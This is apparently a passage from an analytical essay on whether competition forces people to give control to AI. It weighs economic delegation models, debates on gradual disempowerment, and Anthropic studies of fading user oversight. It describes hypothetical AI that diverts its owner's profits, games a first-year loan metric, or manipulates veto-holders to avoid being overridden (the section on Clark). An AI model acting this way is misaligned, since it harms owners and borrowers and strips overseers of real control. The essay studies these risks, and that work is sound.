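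A small calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that each percentage point of influence people lose causes them to lose another *g* points, which cause further losses in turn. If *g* is below 1, an initial loss of one point grows to a total of

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

At a *g* of 0.8, the loss stops growing at five points, or at two if resistance lowers *g* to 0.5. At a *g* of 1.2, the loss keeps growing until people have no influence left, but resistance that lowered *g* by 0.3, to 0.9, would stop it at ten points. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if *g* stays at 1 or more even after people resist, and Jedlička's holds only if resistance brings it below 1, but neither has measured *g*.

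Jedlička's examples show that people resist, but with mixed results. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. The government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. American screenwriters did better in 2023, when they went on strike and won rules on how studios may use AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers.

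The screenwriters could win because the studios still needed them. Resistance is therefore much more likely to work while AI is still replacing people than after it has replaced them. It may begin before then, since Jedlička argues that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval, a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to automate at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ. This makes a permanent, worldwide loss of control less likely. A country that still trained its own doctors and inspectors could teach others, much as the lender's last ten officers could train their successors. It would have to withstand pressure from more automated rivals in the meantime, but states rarely disappear, and training some people without AI costs little.

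Even a population that had the skills and wanted control back might be met with force. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security services to contain any revolt. Governments have often fallen when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, and protesters could not count on such a refusal if machines had replaced the soldiers.

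## Handing over tasks or handing over goals

Machines could replace every soldier, inspector and loan officer while a few people still owned the machines and decided what they were for. If the automatic lender's owner dismisses her last employee, she has handed over all its tasks, but she still controls its goals if she can tell the AI to stop lending and give the money to a hospital. The competition argument's strong conclusion follows only if competition takes that power from her too.

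*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by Davidson, argues that competition doesn't force people to hand control to AI. An owner can compete by letting AI make as much money as possible for her with "0 oversight", and she still owns the money. If AIs do all the work, people earn no wages, but all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Davidson sees no competitive pressure on them to let AIs own capital as well. Even if AIs did earn wages, their owners could make more AIs until wages barely covered the cost of running them.

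Requiring human approval delays every loan, but the owner's right to decide what the profits are for puts the lender at almost no disadvantage until the owner uses it. A rival whose AI kept the profits for itself would make the same loans at the same speed, so it would not gain any customers by doing this.

Davidson expects wealth and power to become very concentrated, but he doubts that the few people at the top would lose control too, since truthful AI could warn them in time to make a deal. This assumes that people have solved alignment, meaning that AI reliably does what the people it works for want. If they have, he guesses that everyone losing control is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes these notes as very rough.

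### Copying a rival's strategy

Davidson's owner can compete because she can do whatever a more ruthless rival does and keep her own aims for later. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) stated this idea in general form earlier. The name comes from a proof about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then copy that strategy, so the second player can't have one.

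In Christiano's version, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, people with similar resources have a similar strategy that gains them about as much. Their influence is flexible, because they can decide later how to use it. Suppose people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1 percent. If people split into 99 equal groups and each group copies the AI's strategy, people should still have about 99 percent at the end.

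Christiano offered this as an assumption to examine, not as a prediction. It fails if people can't build an AI that is as capable as the unaligned one and willing to work for them, or if they give their AI poor instructions. An owner who orders her AI to start a car company may lose to an AI that has found a better business. Christiano was thinking of a broader instruction, "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control". Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also defer to her when she is mistaken, and that she may be unable to understand the strategy she needs to copy. Christiano also worried that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

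Even if people know how to build an obedient AI, they might not use it. One of Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* argued in reply to Davidson that safety may reduce performance so much that competition prevents people from adopting it. Suppose an obedient AI earns its owner 5 percent a year, while a disobedient one earns 10 percent but diverts two fifths of that to its own aims, leaving the owner 6 percent. An owner who starts with $100 million has $432 million after 30 years with the obedient AI and $574 million with the disobedient one. But if the disobedient AI reinvests what it diverts at the same 10 percent, it has about $1.17 billion by then. The owner's wealth has grown faster than that of every rival who used the obedient AI, but her share of what she and her AI control has fallen to a third.

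In this example, competition rewards people for giving up control over goals a little at a time. The result depends on the performance gap and on the AI being able to keep what it diverts. At 8 percent, the wayward AI would leave its owner with 4.8 percent, and she would do better with the obedient one. Davidson doubts that AI would remain too obedient to seize power but not obedient enough to serve its owner. People could set millions of AIs to work on the fault for years. The AIs would either make progress or sabotage the work, in which case people would face the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

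### When a different goal earns more

Economists have found that an owner can sometimes profit by giving a manager a goal that the owner doesn't share. John Vickers gave an example in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985). A newcomer considers entering a monopolist's market. If the newcomer enters, the monopolist earns more by sharing the market than by starting a price war, so the newcomer expects no war and enters. But if the monopolist's manager would rather fight than share the market, the newcomer stays out. The owner then makes more profit than she would have with a manager who cared only about profit.

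*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to make. The price is *P* = *a* − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output, and each unit costs *c*. If *a* is 2, *c* is 1 and both managers maximise profit, each firm makes a third of a unit and earns 0.111.

Now one owner tells her manager to maximise a mixture of 75 percent profit and 25 percent sales revenue. Revenue ignores costs, so the manager acts as if a unit cost only 0.75 and makes half a unit. The rival's manager knows this and cuts his own output to a quarter of a unit, because matching the first manager's output would push the price down too far. The first owner earns 0.125 and the rival earns 0.0625.

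The rival's owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best mixture given the other's, both put a 20 percent weight on revenue, and each firm makes 0.4 units and earns only 0.08. If only one owner went back to pure profit, that owner would earn 0.071, so neither does. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini call this a typical prisoner's dilemma, though they find that it can disappear if managers bargain with owners over their contracts.

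The gain depends on the owner being unable to change her manager's instructions later. If she could secretly tell him to pursue profit again after the rival had cut its output to a quarter of a unit, he would make three eighths of a unit and she would earn 0.141 instead of 0.125. A rival that suspected this would not cut its output. Fershtman and Judd therefore assume that managers know one another's contracts and that owners seldom change them.

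An owner can gain from handing over a decision precisely because she can't take it back. This is the best economic reason to think that competition could make people give up goals as well as tasks. But she gains only if others can check that she is committed. AI might make this easier if rivals could inspect an AI's instructions and see that nobody could rewrite them. Davidson notes, while arguing against his own position, that a country might refuse to let a rival inspect its AI for fear of revealing secrets.

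The effect also fades as the number of firms grows. With the same demand and cost, the weight on revenue falls to about 9 percent among ten firms and below 5 percent among twenty. The pressure to change a manager's goal is therefore strongest when there are few rivals, which is also when an agreement not to change it is most likely to hold. The effect reverses if firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price. Each owner then wants a manager who is less aggressive than a profit-maximiser, because a rival that expects high prices will raise its own. Both owners earn more, and their customers pay higher prices. The two lenders are closer to this case, since they compete on interest rates and service.

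In all these models the owner picks the manager's goal because it serves her own. Governments can gain in the same way. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee 1989) considers a government that wants people to expect tax audits but is tempted, once the returns have arrived, to save money by auditing fewer of them. By giving a manager authority over audits and a simple incentive scheme, the government can achieve what it could otherwise achieve only by binding itself completely. If it can appoint a new manager in five years, it has given up the decision about audits for a while but kept the power to set goals. An owner who locked an AI's goal forever would have lost that power, even though she chose the goal.

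### Owning a company without directing it

Goals can also change without anyone choosing new ones. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what happens. In their model, an owner and an employee each try to learn which projects are good. The owner chooses if she learns enough; otherwise she accepts the employee's recommendation, because choosing blindly could be disastrous.

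Let *E* be the chance that the owner is well informed about a decision and *e* the chance that the employee is. The employee then has real authority over a share of decisions equal to

(1 − *E*) × *e*

If the lender's AI is always well informed and the owner can study only one decision in 100, the AI has real authority over 99 percent of them. This does her no harm if the AI's goals match hers. But suppose she has told it to make profitable loans to people who can afford them. She hasn't said what a borrower with an irregular income can afford, so the AI has to decide that itself. She can't follow 10,000 loans a day, so she judges the AI by how much its loans earn in their first year. One kind of loan earns $200 in the first year and $800 over its life. Another earns $400 in the first year but loses $500 overall, because many borrowers eventually default. The AI makes the second kind because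 it earns more in the first year, even though these loans lose money and many of the borrowers can't afford them.

The AI agents in Pinter's model have real authority in this sense when they divert computing capacity that their owner can't monitor. Competition can make the problem worse, since a lender that reports $400 a loan may draw investors away from one that reports $200. But the owner still has formal authority and can change the measure when the losses appear. She is less likely to notice the harm to borrowers who go hungry to keep up their payments, because those borrowers don't default.

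Kulveit replied to Davidson that formal power may not remain real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, as its predecessors did from about the 13th century. Kings once had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but the king now has almost no say.

Another reader objected that kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders than a gradual slide. The reader also suggested a quieter cause, that the best writers were mostly commoners, and some of the kings and nobles who read them came to agree that royalty and nobility should have less power.

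Kulveit also thinks that the people nominally in charge of large organisations often serve the organisation more than it serves them. An AI that a government has trained to serve the state might therefore treat the president as just another official. Davidson asks why presidents wouldn't anticipate this and change the AI's goals. To do that, they would need to understand what the AI was doing, which is hard for someone who has lost real authority. Random checks, like those on the lender's loans, would help them keep some authority.

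GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, argues that people could lose control of AIs even if they knew how to build ones that shut down when asked. Organisations that sometimes shut down their AIs may lose to those that never do, and owners would then have a veto they are afraid to use. The damage from a shutdown depends on what happens next. If people have to do the AI's work by hand, it could ruin the firm. If the owner restarts the AI an hour later with new instructions, she loses an hour's business. But GideonF also considers an owner whose new instructions are bad for business.

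### Values that are a handicap

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up that problem in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He distinguishes between the work, the values that direct it, and the things people value. When a parent hires a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the work, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what the parent values. Carlsmith expects human work to become hopelessly uncompetitive. Human values could still compete if AIs served them as effectively as any other values, but he thinks some values may be a disadvantage even then.

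Carlsmith contrasts this with an arms race, in which both sides would rather spend less on weapons and can agree to do so if each can trust the other. An agreement doesn't help against what he calls "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In a race to settle space, a locust might burn up most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to live in the galaxy would be slower, and couldn't offer the locust anything it would prefer to burning the galaxy.

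The size of the handicap matters, as it does for firms. Suppose people own 99 percent of everything and spend 2 percent of their wealth each year on living well, while locusts reinvest all of theirs and otherwise grow at the same rate. The locusts catch up in about 230 years. If people have to give up 20 percent a year, they catch up in about 21.

Carlsmith lists other handicaps. Good people may refuse to lie or steal, they have fragile bodies to protect, and they may stop to think while others act. The only reliable defence he sees is to prevent locust-like values from arising or becoming powerful. That would take an authority with enormous power over everyone else, and the prospect frightens him. He admits that he chose the locusts because they would be hard to beat, and nothing guarantees that anyone will build them. He is also unsure that their world would be worthless, since they would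 have to be intelligent and might be conscious.

### Whom the AI serves

Boaz Barak denies that markets will force people to hand over control, partly because he thinks an economy is ultimately about what people value. In his essay on Windows on Theory, he expects AI to change what people value in ways nobody can predict. This is a weak defence for people without money. Carlsmith points out that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the resources behind them, so someone who owns nothing won't affect what firms do, however much they value human control.

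Barak is more persuasive about who should be in charge. More capable AI needs more computing power, data and electricity, so he fears that power will by default end up with a few companies or with the AI itself. He wants checks and balances built into the technology from the start, so that no person, company or AI has a monopoly on intelligence. He would object even to a benevolent AI ruler, because he thinks a model's good character can't replace democracy. Davidson thinks refusing to hand decisions to an aligned AI could be "a grave mistake", since people are often selfish and incompetent. They disagree about whether people need to keep deciding for themselves when an AI would reliably decide in their interest.

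One way to spread power would be to give everybody an AI representative that works only for them. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks this would help a little. But companies and states would have representatives too, and could afford better ones. Companies now rely on human thinking, so someone who sues one has a chance of outwitting its lawyers. A person with a cheap AI might have no chance against a company with the best one available. A company's AIs can also share information and plans more easily than the AIs of separate citizens, which have to reconcile different aims.

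Suppose the lender has overcharged 10,000 borrowers by $500 each. No borrower would sensibly spend more than $500 on AI to dispute the charge. The lender has $5 million at stake, and can use one well-prepared defence against all of them. The borrowers could match the lender by pooling their claims, and their representatives might make that much easier than it is today. Kulveit concludes that people also need institutions that protect their influence, something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

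Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what "aligned" AI is aligned to.

| Whom AI reliably serves | Who probably keeps control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its owner | A few owners | Most people lose their influence |
| An organisation, whoever leads it | Perhaps no one | Leaders approve whatever the AI proposes |
| Each citizen separately | Everyone, but unequally | Companies and states buy better AI |
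| Nobody | No one | AI diverts what people own to its own aims |

Davidson's objection is strongest when AI serves its owner, because competition may leave most people without influence but gives the remaining owners little reason to give up their goals. If AI serves an organisation instead, Kulveit's reply is at its strongest, since obedient AI could keep working without any particular person directing it. A government could try to avoid this by making its AI loyal to the president, but Kulveit points out that this would replace a republic with a personal dictatorship.

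Even with no rivals left, a dictator or a small group of owners might eventually leave no human in control. Kulveit's co-author imagines leaders accepting a century of wealth and power and agreeing that their AI will take over afterwards and do as it pleases. GideonF adds that a dictator might trust an AI more than any human heir, or that owners might come to think it wrong to switch off an AI they had grown fond of.

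## Telling compulsion from choice

An owner who won't switch off an AI because she has grown fond of it has given up control without any pressure from rivals. She may look just like an owner who is afraid to switch hers off because her competitors never do. The test for competitive compulsion is whether an owner would keep human oversight if her rivals kept it too.

To tell whether competition forces a manager to replace her loan officers with AI, it is better to ask how she would vote on a rule that bound every lender, as hockey players voted in secret on helmets, than whether she would keep her officers if her rival kept its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, her lender gains by dismissing them even if the rival keeps its own, so she would seem to be acting by choice. Yet she would welcome a law that kept officers at both lenders, because both would earn more than if neither had any.

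| Manager | If rivals keep their officers | Vote on a binding rule | What would bring officers back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistrustful | Keeps hers | For | A believable promise from rivals |
| Tempted | Dismisses hers | For | A rule that someone enforces |
| Willing | Dismisses hers | Against | A law passed over her objections |

Mistrustful and tempted managers are both under compulsion, because each would prefer a market in which everyone kept oversight. A willing manager would not.

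A manager may choose to hand control to an AI because she trusts it, wants to save on wages, finds approvals tedious or is following a fashion. From outside, a lender whose manager chose this looks the same as one whose manager was compelled. Pressure from investors is harder to classify. Investors who demand cuts because a rival is growing faster are passing competitive pressure on to the manager, but some investors would demand the same cuts from a monopoly.

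The difference between compulsion and choice determines what an agreement could achieve. Suppose 100 lenders have dismissed their loan officers and 30 of the managers regret it. An agreement could cover those 30 lenders, but they would still have to compete with 70 that didn't want to join. If 95 of the managers regretted it, an agreement would be much more likely to work.

### Delegation without a rival

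People also delegate when no competitor threatens them. Australia's welfare agency had no competitors when it automated its debt claims under Robodebt. Private users of AI usually have none either, and AI companies have data on millions of these users.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. Many had apparently switched from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

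Growing trust explains this pattern better than compulsion, since the competition an employer faces doesn't intensify just because an employee goes from her 50th session to her 750th. However, Anthropic did not measure competition, and many of these users probably write software for companies with rivals. The study also compares different people, and the heaviest users may have been keener to delegate from the start. It included only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the results in February had averaged about five a day.

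Users also seem to have delegated less than they could have. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the growth was steady and didn't jump with each new model, Anthropic concluded that its existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. If competition were already forcing everyone to delegate as much as possible, this gap should be smaller. But turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a better model may finish the same job sooner.

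Convenience probably matters as well. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. Approving every step becomes tiresome when there are hundreds. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and couldn't see whether customers' staff checked the work afterwards, so these percentages may understate human review.

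People mostly delegate the execution of work to AI and still decide what the work is for. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a study by Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. In more than half, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. But people set the direction in nearly three quarters, and they usually adapted what Claude produced instead of using it word for word.

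A small minority hand over more than that. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Some users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, complete with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. A few later regretted messages they had sent, and one cluster of comments included the phrase "it wasn't me".

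The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but that is still up to 1,500 conversations in the sample. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since they seldom knew what users did next. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may partly reflect a change in who was giving feedback. Users rated these conversations above average, so some people evidently like being told what to do, and an agreement among rival companies would not change that.

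Choices like these can still put pressure on other people. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the teams produce more, someone who would rather work without AI may have to join one, even though its first members joined willingly. Delegation in an industry could therefore start out voluntary and later become compulsory, and a survey of early adopters would not show the change.

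### When attention wears out

Some people keep approving an AI agent's actions but gradually stop reading them, so they give up oversight without choosing to or being forced to by a rival. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee what its next step could damage, while information arrives faster than she can read it. Because most steps are routine, she falls back on quick judgments. For example, experienced programmers take an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

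Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop through training. If a company trained its agents on approvals from people who had stopped paying attention, the agents could learn to produce work that inattentive people approve. Their position paper draws on research into many kinds of automation, and some of its evidence about AI agents comes from users' own accounts. It makes a good case that attention fades but can't establish how fast.

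Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, so they could be critical when the question seemed worth their time. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining them with the classifier would have raised the total to 89.6 percent.

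The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than people at their jobs. Anthropic was also promoting the classifier, though it still advises people to review risky changes to live systems themselves. Even so, an agreement requiring companies to keep such requests would have preserved very little human control.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several plans. Users who had never chosen a setting began to delegate more because the company had chosen for them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how autonomous an agent is instead of treating autonomy as an inevitable result of its abilities. A developer may itself face competitive pressure to make its product less tiresome, even if its users have no rivals.

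Fading attention complicates the test for compulsion. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a system that made predictions. Over successive rounds they became less likely to overrule its mistakes, and after they lost access to it they performed worse than people who had never had it. Someone in that position might sincerely vote against a rule requiring human review because she no longer trusts her own judgment, though she could have voted differently a year earlier.

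Mitchell and colleagues recommend remedies aimed at overseers, such as rotating staff, teaching them to notice fatigue and adding deliberate pauses before important decisions. A monopoly could adopt these immediately. A firm with rivals might hesitate because of the cost. In that case, competition could help the inattention persist even though it didn't cause it.

### What companies give as their reasons

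Companies sometimes say that competitors left them no choice. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. This is a clear case of a company giving up a restraint and blaming competition, although the pledge concerned the development of AI rather than human approval of particular decisions.

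The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem". If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It was responding to what rivals might do, as states often are when they arm.

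An appendix comes close to stating a test for compulsion. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own work until it can do so. It also promises to delay if it has a clear lead and lacks such a case itself. One would expect these promises from a company that wants to be careful and fears its rivals. But Anthropic judges whether the conditions hold, and a single competitor with a highly capable model and no such case releases it from the promise to match the others.

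Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, gave a different main reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the change was "first and foremost" about correcting design flaws. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds could have required a long pause, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He also thought some of the required protections were impossible to build in time, and that achievable goals would get more safety work done.

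Karnofsky allowed that slowing down might be right if everyone else did the same, though he thought this implausible. He denied that AI companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see another's pause as an opportunity. But a company that would exploit a rival's pause might still support one that bound everyone, so his point doesn't settle whether those companies are racing willingly or are merely tempted.

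GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification, so the company and the person who led the change emphasize different reasons. Both reasons may be true, but both are also convenient, because blaming competitors makes a retreat look unavoidable and blaming the policy's design makes it look like an improvement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi focuses largely on whether people can trust Anthropic's commitments.

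Actions that put a company at a disadvantage, such as the pauses of summer 2026, are better evidence than its explanations. If the conditions in Anthropic's appendix are ever met, outsiders will be able to see whether the company delays as promised. Support for a binding law is also some evidence, as it was with the Staffordshire potters, but it is weaker if the law would hurt newcomers more than the company asking for it.

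Surveys of executives have a similar weakness. A manager who reports that she adopted AI for fear of falling behind may be describing compulsion or excusing layoffs she wanted anyway. She may also have kept every human check. Researchers could better distinguish these cases by asking managers anonymously whether they had reduced oversight, and then how they would vote on a rule that made all their competitors restore it.

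### Losing control to a single system

People could also lose effective control if there were only one AI system and nobody competing to use it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers a capable agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. Because an override could prevent it from achieving its goal, the agent has a reason to make an override less likely. This applies to any goal that the agent can achieve without the people who can override it.

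Giving the agent a benevolent goal doesn't remove this reason. An agent whose goal is human welfare can't achieve it by killing everyone, but it might influence the few people who hold the veto, or make itself so useful that they never veto anything. People would then have only nominal control.

Clark estimates how many people would have to hold the veto to deter such an agent. The estimate assumes that the agent adds up everyone's welfare equally and that capturing the veto-holders harms only them, along with some further simplifying assumptions. The harm then outweighs the benefit only if the veto-holders make up at least as large a share of the population as the share of its goal that the agent would recover by capturing them. If the threat of an override makes the agent give up 1 percent of its goal and capture would remove the whole threat, 80 million of the world's 8 billion people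 would have to hold the veto, so a committee of 1,000 would be far too small.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the conclusion depends on the agent being certain of its goal and its own competence. Clark accepts that an agent which expected people to correct its mistakes would have a reason to protect their veto. He also concedes that an agent with an incentive to manage the veto might not do so, because the effort might exceed the benefit, and that people dispute how many real systems have this kind of certainty. But if the argument is right about even some systems, finding that people had only nominal control would not show that competition had caused them to lose real control. An agreement among rivals would not solve the problem either, since people could lose control to a system that had no rivals.

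### A study that could separate them

A convincing study would need a change in competition that the firms did not cause, a measure of human oversight, and similar firms that the change did not affect. Economists have already met parts of this standard in other fields. Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper and colleagues studied public hospitals in England in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015). Governments avoid closing hospitals where they expect a close election, so some areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how well they are managed. The paper estimated that one additional rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations.

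Competition can evidently change how an organisation works, but that study did not measure oversight of machines. The study of 802 software developers measured human review, but only at one company, so it could not show how much review would have remained under weaker competition.

Researchers could combine the two by studying lending. From the 1970s to the 1990s, most American states relaxed their limits on bank branches at different times, and economists compared states that had opened their markets with those that had not. If states now admitted fully automatic lenders on different dates, researchers could follow the established lenders in states that had admitted them and states that had not. They could record how many loans a person reviewed, how long each review took, how many planted bad applications the reviewers caught, and whether owners who tried to change the AI's aims succeeded.

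Suppose the share of loans that people review falls from 80 to 50 percent in states where automatic lenders have arrived, and from 80 to 65 percent in states where they haven't. If the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, competition explains 15 points of the 30-point fall, and trust, habit, cost-cutting and everything else the groups share explain the other 15. A researcher who looked only at the first group would have attributed all 30 points to competition, twice its actual effect. The comparison would fail if states opened their markets because their lenders were already automating, so researchers would have to check that the share was changing at the same rate in both groups before the automatic lenders arrived.

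Even those 15 points might not all be due to compulsion. The newcomers would show established lenders that automatic approval works, and some managers might copy it gladly. One way to check is to look at lenders that could observe the newcomers without losing customers to them, such as those that lend only to members of one profession. If they dropped their loan officers as fast as the lenders facing competition did, the managers were probably adopting a method they liked, not acting out of fear.

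The researchers could then look at what happened when the pressure eased, for instance if a state required every lender to review a minimum share of its loans. Managers who had acted willingly would do the minimum and lobby against the rule. Those who had acted under compulsion would support it, and mistrustful managers might review more than the minimum once they believed their rivals would too. Some lenders might want officers back but be unable to find any, so the researchers would have to record attempts to hire as well as actual hires.
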